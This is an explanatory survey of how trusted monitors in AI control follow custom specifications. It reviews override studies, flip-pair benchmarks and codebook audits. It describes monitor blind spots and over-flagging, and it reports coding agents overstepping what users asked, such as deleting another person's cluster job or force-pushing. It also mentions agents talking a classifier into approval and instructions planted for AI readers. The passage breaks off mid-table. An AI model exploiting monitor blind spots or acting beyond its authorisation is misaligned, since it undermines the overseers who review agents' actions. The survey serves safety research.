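# How faithfully trusted monitors follow custom specifications in AI control

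## What is a trusted monitor asked to do?

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that studies how to get useful work from a capable AI model without first having to establish that the model is trustworthy. Usually, the capable model writes code, runs commands and moves files, while a second model, the monitor, reads each output or action and scores how likely it is to be a violation. High-scoring actions go to a human reviewer or to a slower, more expensive check, and the rest go ahead. Reviewers have time for only a small share of what an agent does, so every needless flag takes up time they might have needed for a real violation.

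A trusted monitor is a model whose developers are confident that it is not working against them. It is often weaker than the model it watches, because developers can more easily rule out hidden scheming in a less capable system. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities, describes a general setup in which humans and "relatively trusted weaker systems" together monitor smarter systems that nobody has grounds to trust. It also warns that the alignment of the overseeing models is unverified.

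Companies now use versions of this arrangement. Google DeepMind's plan assumes, for security purposes, that a powerful agent might be misaligned, and it includes AI "supervisors" that review an agent's reasoning, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026). Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) describes one of the plan's measures as a less sophisticated but trusted model that reads the agent's reasoning.

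A monitor can also be a strong model. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it monitored its internal coding agents with its most powerful model, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, and that the monitor received everything the agent had seen and done. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several layers that were in place by October: probes that read a model's internal activations, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

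Whether such monitors deserve trust is itself an open question. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that AI monitors, often built from developers' own internal models, are now the main oversight of agents inside the companies, and they treat "the monitors are trusted" as a claim for independent evaluators to test. Even a monitor with no hidden aims can flag the wrong actions, because its training may have given it a different idea of what counts as wrong from the one that applies where it works.

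Axios reports that Google DeepMind analysed about a million coding-agent tasks and found that most flagged incidents came from agents that misunderstood an instruction or pursued a goal too aggressively. Few such actions look harmful on their own. The same command to delete a directory can be routine work or a serious incident, depending on whether the user wanted the directory gone.

### Why operators write their own rules

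A monitor's specification is the set of written rules that state what it must flag and what it must let pass. Researchers also call it a policy, a rubric or a codebook.

A modern language model has a trained sense of what is harmful, but an operator still needs to give it a specification. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) explain in *Alignment Inertia* that general-purpose training has to serve many applications at once, while the organisations that deploy a model differ in their institutional policies, their users and the risks they will accept. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced two open models that classify text under whatever policy a developer supplies, gives two examples. A forum for video-game players may want to pick out posts about cheating in the game, and a product-review site may want to screen for reviews that look fake. A general sense of harm gives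 a model little basis for flagging a post about cheating in a game, or a competent fake review that reads like a real one.

The older way to meet such needs was to train a classifier on thousands of labelled examples. The classifier inferred a boundary from the labels without being given the policy, so changing the policy meant retraining. Supplying the policy at run time lets an operator change a rule by editing a sentence. However, OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the model that reads the policy. The newer method also assumes that the model will apply the policy it is given, which the older method did not need to assume.

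OpenAI's models label messages and chats. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on a user's machine and uses a monitor more like the one in AI control. Claude Code used to ask for approval before each risky step, and users accepted 93% of the prompts, often, it seems, without reading them closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a classifier, itself a language model, replaced these prompts and judges each consequential action before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in the company's testing the classifier caught more dangerous commands than manual review did.

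The prompt of that classifier is a fixed template with three slots for the operator: what counts as trusted in this environment, what to block, and what exceptions to allow. The slots exist because any general list of dangers fails in two directions. Out of the box the classifier trusts only the repository in which the user is working and that repository's configured remotes. Anthropic's configuration guide explains that it will therefore block a push to the company's own source-control organisation, or a write to the team's own cloud storage, until somebody lists these as trusted. In the other direction, the guide tells operators to add rules for destructive risks that are specific to their environment and that the defaults miss. (The defaults are written rules too, so they belong to the specification and not to the model's training. They suffer from the same limitation, though: whoever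 wrote them had never seen the operator's servers.)

Whether an action is dangerous can depend on details of the particular situation. In one entry in Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent queried the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name, and tried to delete it. Cancelling a job is ordinary, and this attempt was dangerous only because the job might have belonged to someone else.

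### The maintenance agent

A small invented case will serve as the running example. A company uses an AI agent to maintain its servers, and a trusted monitor reads what the agent does. The specification has two rules:

- Bulk deletion inside the directory /scratch is permitted.
- Any edit to the file rates.csv is a violation unless the task cites an approved ticket.

The directory holds temporary files that other programs can regenerate. The file holds prices that the billing system reads every night, and the company wants to be able to trace each change to a person who approved it.

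Now the agent deletes 40,000 files from /scratch with a single recursive command. The specification permits this, although it would look alarming to anyone who does not know the company. Later the agent changes 0.775 to 0.175 in rates.csv to correct what appears to be a typo. The edit looks careful, but it violates the specification because the task cites no ticket.

Without the rules, the monitor would have to judge these two actions from its training alone. The verdict it tends to give that way is its prior, and we can estimate it by asking the monitor for a verdict with no specification. Barreto and colleagues did this for content moderation. They gave two open models of seven to eight billion parameters a set of medical claims and a set of social-media posts, and asked for a verdict of "remove" or "allow" without giving any criteria. Then they supplied a policy and looked at which verdicts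 changed. They caution that asking without a policy gives a noisy estimate of the prior, since a model's answers vary from run to run and with the wording of the question.

Priors also differ between models. Given the same 500 medical claims and no policy, Llama-3.1-8B chose to remove 31.4% and Mistral-7B 62.0%. These are small models judging text, and the figures don't measure how models monitor agents. But if two models of similar size can differ by a factor of two on the same claims, an operator who replaces one monitor with another should expect the new one to disagree with the same specification in different places.

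Adherence is the degree to which a monitor's verdicts follow the supplied specification and change when the specification changes. The table shows where adherence can be observed by comparing the correct verdict under the specification with the verdict expected from the monitor's prior. It assumes that this prior matches the appearances described above.

| | Prior flags | Prior passes |
|---|---|---|
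| Specification flags | Agreement: the agent sets every price in rates.csv to zero, with no ticket | Conflict: the agent corrects one digit in rates.csv, with no ticket |
| Specification permits | Conflict: the agent deletes 40,000 files inside /scratch | Agreement: the agent updates one price, and the task cites an approved ticket |

Suppose one monitor applies the two rules exactly, and another ignores them and relies on its training. Both flag the zeroed prices and pass the update with a ticket, so testing them on these actions cannot distinguish them. They give opposite answers on the deletion and the corrected digit. These are conflict cases, where the prior from training and the specification call for opposite verdicts, and only such cases show which of the two a monitor follows.

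A monitor can score well on a test while ignoring its specification. If 960 of 1,000 logged actions fall in the agreement cells, such a monitor is right 96% of the time.

Each conflict cell has its own kind of error. Over-flagging means flagging something that the specification permits, such as the deletion in /scratch. A blind spot is a kind of violation that the monitor regularly passes. For example, a monitor has a blind spot if it passes every small, tidy-looking edit to rates.csv, whereas a single missed edit may be an accident. Over-flagging is easier to notice, because somebody has to review the flags and will eventually complain. A blind spot produces no flag, so the company may learn of it only when a customer disputes a bill.

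Barreto and colleagues measure only conflicts, for the reason just given, and they found that neither model followed the supplied policy in all of them. But their sorting is coarser than the table's. They count every item that a model removed at baseline as a conflict with the more permissive policy, even though that policy still requires removing some content, such as medical claims that contradict scientific consensus. Some of those items must therefore belong in an agreement cell. To identify a conflict, a tester needs the item's label under the specification as well as under the prior.

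### Actions that no rule covers

The two rules don't cover most of what a maintenance agent could do. Suppose the agent switches off logging on one of the servers. Neither rule mentions logging, so the specification doesn't determine a correct verdict, and no verdict would count as over-flagging or a blind spot. The monitor must still return one, and unless the operator has written a rule for unlisted cases, it has to rely almost entirely on its prior.

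This happens in deployed systems. By default, Claude Code's classifier allows pushes to the branches of the user's own repository, but that permission does not cover a secondary branch whose name marks it as a deployment target, such as "production". According to Anthropic's guide, the classifier judges such a push "on its own terms". Anthropic also narrows the gap with a general instruction in the fixed template to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

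Operators usually want a monitor to use its prior, meaning its trained sense of harm, when the rules don't cover an action. Nobody can list every way to damage a server, and a monitor that passed everything its rules failed to name would be close to useless. The request is delicate because the prior should have no effect where the rules do apply.

### Four reasons for a wrong verdict

When the monitor flags the permitted deletion, its verdict matches its prior, but at least three other faults could have produced the same flag.

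The monitor may have misinterpreted the rule. It might take "bulk deletion" to mean a few dozen files, or miss the word "unless" and flag every edit to rates.csv, even when there is a ticket. Plainer wording or a more capable monitor may fix this.

The monitor may also have lacked a fact it needed. If the ticket number appears in the task description and the monitor receives only the agent's commands, it cannot tell an approved edit from an unapproved one, however the rule is worded. Anthropic accepted a limitation of this kind on purpose. Its classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the tools' results. When the user has never mentioned "job abc123", the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found that job in a query or made it up. Anthropic removed this text so that an agent could not talk the classifier into approval and so that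 hostile instructions planted in a file or web page would not reach it. More context does not always help, since restoring the removed text also made the classifier perform worse on a test set of overeager actions.

The monitor's prior can also override the rule. In this case the monitor could restate the rule correctly if asked, and the path /scratch is in its input, but it flags the deletion anyway. This is a failure of adherence in the strict sense, and it is the hardest of the four to establish because a tester has to rule out the other three first.

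Finally, the rule may be ambiguous. Two careful people might disagree about whether a script that regenerates rates.csv from a database "edits" the file, or whether a link in /scratch that leads to another directory counts as "inside" /scratch. In such cases, a verdict is wrong only relative to what the operator meant. The monitor may also fall back on its prior and choose the reading that fits its training. Claude Code includes a command that reviews an operator's custom rules and points out entries that are ambiguous, redundant or likely to cause false alarms.

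Real errors do not always fit a single category. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 dangerous actions that overeager agents had attempted in real sessions, and the classifier let through 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. This error could be described as a misunderstood rule or blamed on the vagueness of "consent". Anthropic tried to fix it by changing the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

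## How often does trained judgement override the written specification?

In September 2026, Barreto and colleagues measured how often a written policy moves a model's verdict away from its prior. Their evidence is direct, but it comes from two small text models, neither of which was monitoring an agent. The results also depend considerably on their coarse method of counting conflicts.

### Counting the verdicts that change

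Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B first gave their verdicts without a policy, REMOVE or ALLOW, on 500 health claims and 500 social-media posts. The posts came from a dataset with three labels: 150 were hate speech, 200 were offensive and 150 were neither. (The paper prints the same baseline prompt for both sets, with the words "health claim" in it. If the researchers used it unchanged on the posts, that baseline is noisier than the medical one.)

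The researchers wrote their policies only after seeing these answers, so that one policy would be looser than the models' habits and the other tighter:

- For health claims, the permissive policy allows unproven and disputed claims and removes only those that contradict established scientific consensus. The restrictive policy removes any claim without clear mainstream support and adds "When in doubt, remove."
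- For posts, the permissive policy removes only explicit dehumanisation based on characteristics such as race or religion. The restrictive policy removes slurs and anything offensive or disrespectful, whatever the intent.

The researchers put each policy in the system prompt, where an operator puts standing instructions, and included no worked examples. They chose open models because a commercial provider may add hidden instructions, and a model that doesn't follow the operator's policy might be following those instead.

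Their measure is the Override Success Rate, or OSR. Let $D$ be the set of items on which the baseline verdict conflicts with the new policy. Then

$$\text{OSR} = \frac{\text{items in } D \text{ whose verdict changes under the policy}}{\text{all items in } D}$$

The paper calls the remainder, $1 - \text{OSR}$, alignment inertia. For the permissive policy, $D$ contains every item the model removed at baseline, and for the restrictive policy it contains every item the model allowed.

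A model over-flags when its verdict wrongly stays at REMOVE under the permissive policy, and it misses a violation when its verdict wrongly stays at ALLOW under the restrictive one. A model that misses most claims of one kind has a blind spot for that kind.

The counts in this table come from multiplying the paper's percentages by 500.

| Model and material | Permissive: items in D | Changed | OSR | Restrictive: items in D | Changed | OSR |
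|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, health claims | 157 | 109 | 69.4% | 343 | 35 | 10.2% |
| Mistral, health claims | 310 | 248 | 80.0% | 190 | 128 | 67.4% |
| Llama, posts | 373 | 190 | 50.9% | 127 | 61 | 48.0% |
| Mistral, posts | 414 | 304 | 73.4% | 86 | 50 | 58.1% |

Llama allowed 343 of the 500 health claims at baseline. Under a policy of removing anything contested or weakly supported, it changed about 35 of those verdicts and kept the other 308. Under the permissive policy, it changed 109 of the 157 verdicts on claims it had not allowed at baseline. A single figure for how well Llama follows instructions would be misleading, because it loosened its verdicts far more often than it tightened them.

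### Which of these cases were real conflicts?

The two sets add up to 500 in every row of the table because they include items on which the baseline and the policy agree. For example, when Llama still allows a true health claim under the restrictive policy, the paper counts this as a failure to override, even though the verdict is correct.

Fortunately, the paper also gives OSR for each class of item, along with a table of the verdict that each policy requires for each class. Together these are enough to recover the real conflicts, to within a case or two. Of Llama's 343 health claims, about 213 were true claims that the restrictive policy permits. The other 130 were false, mixed or unproven, and Llama changed its verdict on about 22 of them. The same calculation for the other rows gives this:

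| Model and material | Permitted items still removed (permissive policy) | Forbidden items still allowed (restrictive policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, health claims | 14 of 70 (20%) | 108 of 130 (83%) |
| Mistral, health claims | 20 of 194 (10%) | 19 of 73 (26%) |
| Llama, posts | 71 of 227 (31%) | 4 of 28 (14%) |
| Mistral, posts | 43 of 265 (16%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |

After the correction, the two kinds of error still differ in frequency, but the same kind is no longer always more common. On health claims, both models missed violations more often than they over-flagged. On posts, they over-flagged more often, but there were too few forbidden posts for this result to be reliable.

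OSR also gives credit for changes that the policy did not ask for. Llama's 109 changes under the permissive medical policy include about 53 false claims that it had correctly removed at baseline but then allowed, although the policy still requires removing them. A model that answered ALLOW to everything under this policy would score 100%. Llama may have responded partly to the policy's lenient tone rather than to what it permits.

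The prior may override the rule in fewer cases than the 83% suggests. The restrictive policy asks whether a claim has mainstream medical support, and a small model may lack that information. If Llama misclassifies a half-true claim as well established, it can apply the rule faithfully and still answer ALLOW. That error would come from a missing fact rather than from the prior, and clearer instructions would not fix it. For slurs, which are visible in the post itself, Llama changed 24 of the 28 verdicts that the restrictive policy required it to change. The medical labels are also rough, since a claim that the dataset marks as true may still lack the "clear mainstream medical consensus" that the prompt requires.

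Barreto and colleagues argue that the retained verdicts reflect a settled preference, because the models gave them high probability. The mean probability of the retained answer ranged from 41.1% to 94.7% across the eight conditions in their table. (Their text gives the minimum as 60.9%, which leaves out Mistral on health claims under the permissive policy.) For Llama the mean was at least 72.8%, so its retained verdicts were mostly not near-ties. But a model can also be confident because it has read the policy correctly. Of the 183 posts that Llama kept removing under the permissive policy, about 112 were hate speech, which the policy labels REMOVE.

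### Fine-tuning changed fewer verdicts, which was sometimes right

An operator who can't change a model's verdicts with a prompt might try to retrain it. The researchers fine-tuned both models with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Where the data allowed, they used 1,500 examples labelled with the verdicts the target policy requires. They then ran the same 500-item tests. This table gives OSR before and after fine-tuning.

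| Model | Health claims, permissive | Health claims, restrictive | Posts, permissive | Posts, restrictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 69.4% → 33.1% | 10.2% → 45.2% | 50.9% → 60.6% | 48.0% → 21.3% |
| Mistral | 80.0% → 59.0% | 67.4% → 49.5% | 73.4% → 64.0% | 58.1% → 11.6% |

OSR fell in six of the eight conditions. In three of the medical conditions, the researchers ran out of training examples at a little over 500. For the permissive policy, this left a training set of mostly REMOVE verdicts, which probably taught the model the opposite of what they wanted.

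That doesn't explain the large drops on posts under the restrictive policy. The paper calls it paradoxical that training a model towards restriction made it less willing to restrict. Sorting the posts by label resolves most of the paradox. Of the 127 posts in Llama's set, 99 were neither hateful nor offensive, so the restrictive policy permits them. Llama wrongly removed 37 of these with only a prompt and 5 after fine-tuning. On the 28 posts that the policy forbids, its correct removals fell only from 24 to 22. Fine-tuning therefore made Llama considerably better at moderating to the specification, even though its OSR fell by more than half.

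Something similar must have happened with Mistral. It changed 40 fewer verdicts after fine-tuning, and at least 27 of those were on posts the policy permits, because only 14 posts in its set were forbidden. The paper gives no breakdown after fine-tuning for the other conditions. Llama's gain on restrictive health claims (from about 35 changes to 155) may be partly real, but at least 25 of the 155 changes were on true claims it should have left alone. So the data support a narrower conclusion than the headline: fine-tuning on the policy did not reliably change verdicts, and we can't tell from OSR alone when it helped.

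The researchers also used TRAK, which estimates how strongly each training example influenced a given output, to investigate why some cases did not change. They tested whether the fine-tuning data had less influence on the unchanged cases than on the changed ones. They report the result as an AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen changed case has a higher influence score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. In their table, the AUC reaches 0.85 in six of the eight conditions (the text says seven). The lowest is 0.462, no better than chance, in one of the conditions with too little training data.

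They infer that the new training signal did not reach the resistant cases. This seems plausible, but in some conditions the difference in influence may partly reflect the difference between permitted and forbidden posts, if most of the unchanged posts are ones the policy permits. The method also traces only the fine-tuning examples, so it cannot identify the earlier training that produced the prior.

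### The same image under two policies

Testing with flip pairs avoids most of this bookkeeping because it needs no estimate of the prior. In a flip pair, the monitor judges the same item twice, once under a specification that permits it and once under one that forbids it. A monitor that ignores its specification will return the same verdict both times and get exactly one of the two right.

In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) built PolicyShiftBench, a test of this kind for images. It has 2,000 questions about 265 images, with 28 policies that cover seven categories of risk in settings such as family platforms, medical education and journalism. All but three of the images appear both with a set of policies that permits them and with a set that forbids them. For instance, the privacy policy for social sharing permits a clear selfie and forbids a photo of a passport, while the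 policy for an identity-verification service does the reverse.

To label each image, the researchers had three vision models record simple facts about it, such as whether it shows a licence plate, and settled disagreements by majority vote. Code then applied each policy's rule to those facts. Every question gives the tested model seven policies, one for each category, and the image is a violation if any of them forbids it. People who answered the questions without seeing the labels agreed with the labels 88% of the time on one half of the benchmark and 90% on the other.

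The Policy Shift Score counts a flip pair as correct only if the model gets both verdicts right. For each image $x$ and risk category $c$, the score is

$$s_{x,c} = \frac{\text{flip pairs with both verdicts right}}{\text{all flip pairs for } x \text{ and } c}$$

and the final score is the average of these fractions. Suppose an image appears under one policy that permits it and two that forbid it. That makes two flip pairs. A model that is right about the permissive policy and only one of the forbidding policies has one correct pair, so it scores one half on that image. Averaging by image in this way stops an image with many policies from dominating the result.

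Here are some of the results, all out of 100 and averaged over the two halves of the benchmark:

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 61.0 | 2.4 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2 | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1 | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
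| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |

Llama Guard 4 and GuardReasoner-VL are guard models, meaning their developers trained them specifically to classify content as safe or unsafe. The other models are general-purpose.

The small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B beats GPT-5.4 on F1, a common summary of a classifier's performance, by 61.0 to 57.8, but it gets almost nothing right on flip pairs.

This is possible because of what F1 measures. It combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of violations that the model flags:

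$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

On the half of PolicyShiftBench whose policies resemble those in the researchers' own training data, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored almost exactly as a monitor that flags every image would. It had an accuracy of 50.0, an F1 of 65.9 and a Policy Shift Score of 2.0. In a test where half the images are violations, a monitor that flags everything has 100% recall and 50% precision, which gives an F1 of about 67. Its Policy Shift Score is zero because it gets the permitted half of every pair wrong.

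A monitor that tossed a coin for each verdict would get both halves of a pair right about a quarter of the time, for a score of roughly 25. Several models in the table score well below that. Since their accuracies are near 50%, they probably gave the same verdict on both halves of most pairs, so their verdicts depended on the image and hardly at all on the policy.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash clearly use the policy, but they handle only about half of the flips correctly. Larger Qwen models did better, and reasoning before answering raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 18.6 to 29.8, but neither solved the problem. A 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained for the task scored 72.1.

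These scores can also reflect errors that don't come from trained judgement overriding a rule. A model that fails to notice a small licence plate will pass the image under both policies, which looks the same as ignoring the policy. The researchers found that many models did better on nudity and violence, which are easy to see, than on privacy or text within images. A model might also lose track of the policies when it is given seven at once. A monitor that reads an agent's commands has less trouble perceiving its input, so it may avoid some of these errors.

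Text guard models, which don't have to interpret images, have shown a similar weakness. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that violated a policy and deleted only the violated rule, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model built to accept custom policies, did so in 36%. However, deleting a rule is weaker than writing a permission, because the specification then doesn't address the conversation and a monitor may have defensible reasons to fall back on its prior.

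### Priors do not always lean towards flagging

The evidence is mixed on whether the main danger of safety training is that it makes a monitor over-flag.

Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, tested image models under five policies of increasing strictness. Their benchmark, SafeEditBench, consists of 62 pairs of images. Each pair has an unsafe image and an edited copy in which an image-editing model has changed only the offending part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. Human annotators labelled every image under all five policies:

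- Level 1 permits everything in the set.
- Level 2 permits sexually suggestive images but forbids such things as extreme violence and the promotion of self-harm.
- Levels 3 and 4 are meant to be close to mainstream norms.
- Level 5 is so strict that a kiss is a violation, and it forbids 59% of the images.

Scores are F1, except at level 1, where there are no violations to find and the researchers used accuracy.

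| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 100 | 0 | 0 | 42.4 | 0 |
| GLM-4V-9B | 0 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 68.0 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 16.1 | 13.6 | 32.6 | 66.0 | 52.3 |

Llama Guard flags too few images, and GLM-4V-9B flags too many. At level 1, where the policy permits every image, Llama Guard got a perfect score by passing them all, while GLM-4V-9B flagged them all. Llama Guard also found no violations at levels 2, 3 and 5. GLM-4V-9B scored 73.4 at level 5, about the same as the 74 a monitor would get by flagging everything, because 59% of the images there are violations. A model could therefore get Llama Guard's level 1 score or GLM-4V-9B's level 5 score without reading the policy.

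Piao and colleagues conclude that models do well under conventional policies and badly under counterintuitive ones, and they suggest a mismatch between the models' safety priors and the rules. Their figures only partly support this, since seven of the nine existing models they tested scored higher at level 5 than at level 3, which is supposed to be conventional. F1 is also hard to compare across levels because it tends to rise with the share of violations. Level 1 provides clearer evidence of a strong prior, because a model only has to pass everything and most of these models could not.

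*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, tested 19 guard models that applied their own criteria. It used more than 150 real safety policies from eight fields, including finance, law and social media, to generate over 100,000 examples, pairing violations with harmless texts on the same topics. On social media, average precision was 0.701 and average recall was 0.479, so the miss rate (the share of violations that a model passes) was about 52%. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, those averages imply a false alarm rate (the share of permitted items that a model flags) of roughly 20%.

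The researchers call this a conservative bias: the models are cautious about flagging. Individual models differ greatly from the average, though. On social media, WildGuard caught more than 85% of the violations and MDJudge 1 caught about 1%. Two operators who each installed a guard model could therefore start with monitors that have opposite tendencies to flag content.

Kang and colleagues ran the models in their default configurations, so their results describe the models' built-in leanings, not how well they follow a supplied policy. But if a monitor by default lets through half of what an ordinary platform forbids, the operator needs the specification mainly to make it flag more, and Llama's results on health claims suggest that a prompt may not be enough for that.

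### Newer models and agent transcripts

None of the results so far comes from a model monitoring agents. The text models in the override study were small, and the most capable models in the flip-pair test, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, judged pictures.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) come closer to answering this question in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* They gave five models records of AI agents' actions and asked whether each record was safe under a written policy. When they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks, each model changed between 32% and 71% of its verdicts. All but one of the 516 changes were from unsafe to safe. GPT-5.6-sol, the newest model in the study, changed 59% of its verdicts.

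Recent models do respond to a specification when they read agent records, and in the intended direction, but it is harder to tell how faithfully they follow it. Weng and colleagues did not restrict the comparison to conflict cases, so some of the unchanged verdicts may have been correct under both policies, and the 59% change does not measure how often trained judgement overrode the specification. A judge that became more lenient whenever it saw lenient wording could produce the same pattern. Llama behaved much like this when it let through 53 false health claims that its permissive policy still forbade.

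## Do monitors apply the definition or the name of the category?

A monitor can respond to a specification without applying its definitions. Llama may have done this in the moderation study, where a policy's lenient tone seemed to make it allow more content of every kind. When a specification names a category and then defines it, a monitor can also ignore the definition and apply the meaning it already associates with the name.

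Suppose the company in the running example adds a rule against sabotage, which it defines as any unrequested change to a backup job and nothing else. If the agent moves a backup from 2 a.m. to 4 a.m. without being asked, to reduce the load on a server, that is sabotage under the rule, though few people would call it that. Most people would call it sabotage if the agent erased the contents of another team's script, but the definition doesn't cover that.

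The 4 a.m. backup and the blanked script are conflict cases, but here a word the operator chose has brought in the monitor's prior. If every unrequested change to a backup job in a test log deleted the whole job, and nothing else in the log looked destructive, the log would contain no such cases and would not show which meaning the monitor applies.

Operators can also forget to define the category. Halterman and Keith (2026) point out in *What is a protest anyway?* that human annotators would ask what an underspecified category means, while a language model can return plausible labels without asking.

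Most of the evidence on names and definitions comes from political science, where researchers write codebooks and increasingly ask language models to apply them. The models in these studies sort news reports and party manifestos into categories, and none of them monitors an agent.

### Seven tests of whether a model uses its codebook

The Crowd Counting Consortium, a protest dataset, excludes labour strikes from "protest", while the CAMEO system for coding political events includes them. A model that applies one fixed definition of protest will classify strikes the same way under both codebooks, and so will be wrong under one of them. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) uses this example to introduce a set of tests that later studies have built on.

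In the preprint, which they posted in 2024, Halterman and Keith (2024) write the assumption they want researchers to give up as

$$E[Y \mid C, X] = E[Y \mid X]$$

where $X$ is the text, $C$ is the codebook and $Y$ is the label. In words, the label depends on the text alone, and the definitions make no difference to it. Their published battery has seven tests:

| Test | What the researchers do | What a failure suggests |
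|---|---|---|
| Legal labels | Check that the model returns only labels from the codebook | It cannot follow basic instructions or recall the list |
| Definition recovery | Paste in a definition word for word and ask for its label | It cannot find parts of the codebook |
| Codebook examples | Paste in the codebook's own examples and ask for their labels | It cannot find parts of the codebook |
| Order | Reverse or shuffle the entries | Its labels depend on where an entry stands |
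| Exclusion rule | Add an exception that depends on a certain word | It overlooks exceptions or reacts to irrelevant words |
| Neutral names | Replace the names with LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and so on | It relies on the names |
| Swapped names | Give each definition the name of another category | It relies on the names |

The first four tests need no hand-labelled data, so a researcher can run them before paying annotators. The exclusion test varies whether the codebook includes an added rule, such as that a category does not apply if the document discusses elephants, and whether the document includes an added sentence about elephants. The model should drop the category only when both are present, and it passes only if it gets all four combinations right.

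Halterman and Keith ran the battery on a codebook with 12 categories of political violence in Pakistan, using open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Three of the four models did well on legal labels, definition recovery and codebook examples, but all four changed some labels when the order of the entries changed. The researchers then gave Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B the remaining tests. Both did poorly on the exclusion rule and labelled less accurately when the original category names were swapped or replaced with neutral ones.

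These models could find a definition in a long prompt and report the name attached to it, so their bad results probably don't come from an inability to find the definition. Applying a definition to a new text is harder than recovering it, which only takes pattern matching.

Mistral-7B had an F1 of 0.53 with the full codebook, 0.29 with only the category names, and 0.20 with the names and their one-sentence definitions, so adding only the definitions to the names seems to have lowered the score. The size of such effects depends on the set-up. In the preprint, the score was 0.51 with the names alone, almost as high as the 0.54 with the full codebook.

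Some of Mistral's ordinary mistakes closely resemble the sabotage case. The Pakistan codebook reserves the label ATTACK_ON_STATE for attacks by the armed forces of another state. In one example from the preprint, Mistral gave this label to a Taliban attack on an army post, even though it described the attackers as "non-state entities" in its explanation. It also offered the welfare label for a sentence about financial support for students, although the manifesto codebook explicitly excludes education from that category. Halterman and Keith picked these examples because they were striking, so they show that such errors happen but not how often. In a sample of 24 outputs on the violence codebook, they attributed 12 to mistakes of meaning or reasoning, a class that also includes errors unrelated to category names.

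### What happens when definitions change places

A low score with swapped names doesn't show whether the model kept to the old meanings or was confused by the strange codebook. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities in an audit, *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (November 2026).

Their codebook is a list of pairs $(\ell_j, d_j)$, where $\ell_j$ is the name of category $j$ and $d_j$ is its definition. They rearrange the names with a permutation $\pi$ that leaves none in place, so that $\pi(j) \neq j$ for every $j$. The new codebook is

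$$\mathcal{D}_\pi = \{(\ell_{\pi(j)}, d_j) : j = 1, \dots, J\}$$

For example, the definition of assassination might be given the name RIOT. If a model then reads a report that human coders classed as an assassination, answering RIOT means it followed the definition, and answering ASSASSINATION means it kept the name's original meaning. Any other name in the codebook counts as "other", and an answer that matches no name is invalid.

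The researchers tested Mistral-7B on 1,000 documents from each of the protest, violence and manifesto datasets that Halterman and Keith had prepared, under ten different rearrangements. The last column below shows how often random guesses among the 8, 12 or 49 names would match the new definition.

| Dataset | Followed new definition | Kept original label | Other label | Invalid | Random guessing |
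|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% | 12.5% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% | 8.3% |
| Party manifestos | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% | 2.0% |

Mistral matched the new definitions about as often as a model picking names at random would. On protests, its weighted F1 was about 0.64 with the correct codebook. When every name was paired with a wrong definition, it still gave 56% of the articles their original label, so the definitions seem to have had little influence there.

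The results were different for the violence codebook. Mistral's F1 with the correct codebook was about 0.55, but after the rearrangement it kept the original label for only 21% of the reports and chose an unrelated one for 65%. The new definitions rarely led it to the right label, but they must have affected its answers a great deal, since so many of them changed.

A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, did better on two of the three datasets. Tested on 200 documents per dataset with a single rearrangement, it followed the new definition in 24.5% of cases on both protests and violence, but in none on manifestos. It kept the original label in 57.0% of cases on protests, 45.0% on violence and 49.5% on manifestos. All of these models are well behind the current frontier, and Mishra and colleagues caution that other models may weigh names and definitions differently.

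### Fine-tuning strengthened the old meanings

Mishra and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset's human labels, using the original names, and repeated the audit with the same documents and rearrangements. The table gives the change in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model and dataset | Change in following the new definition | Change in keeping the original label |
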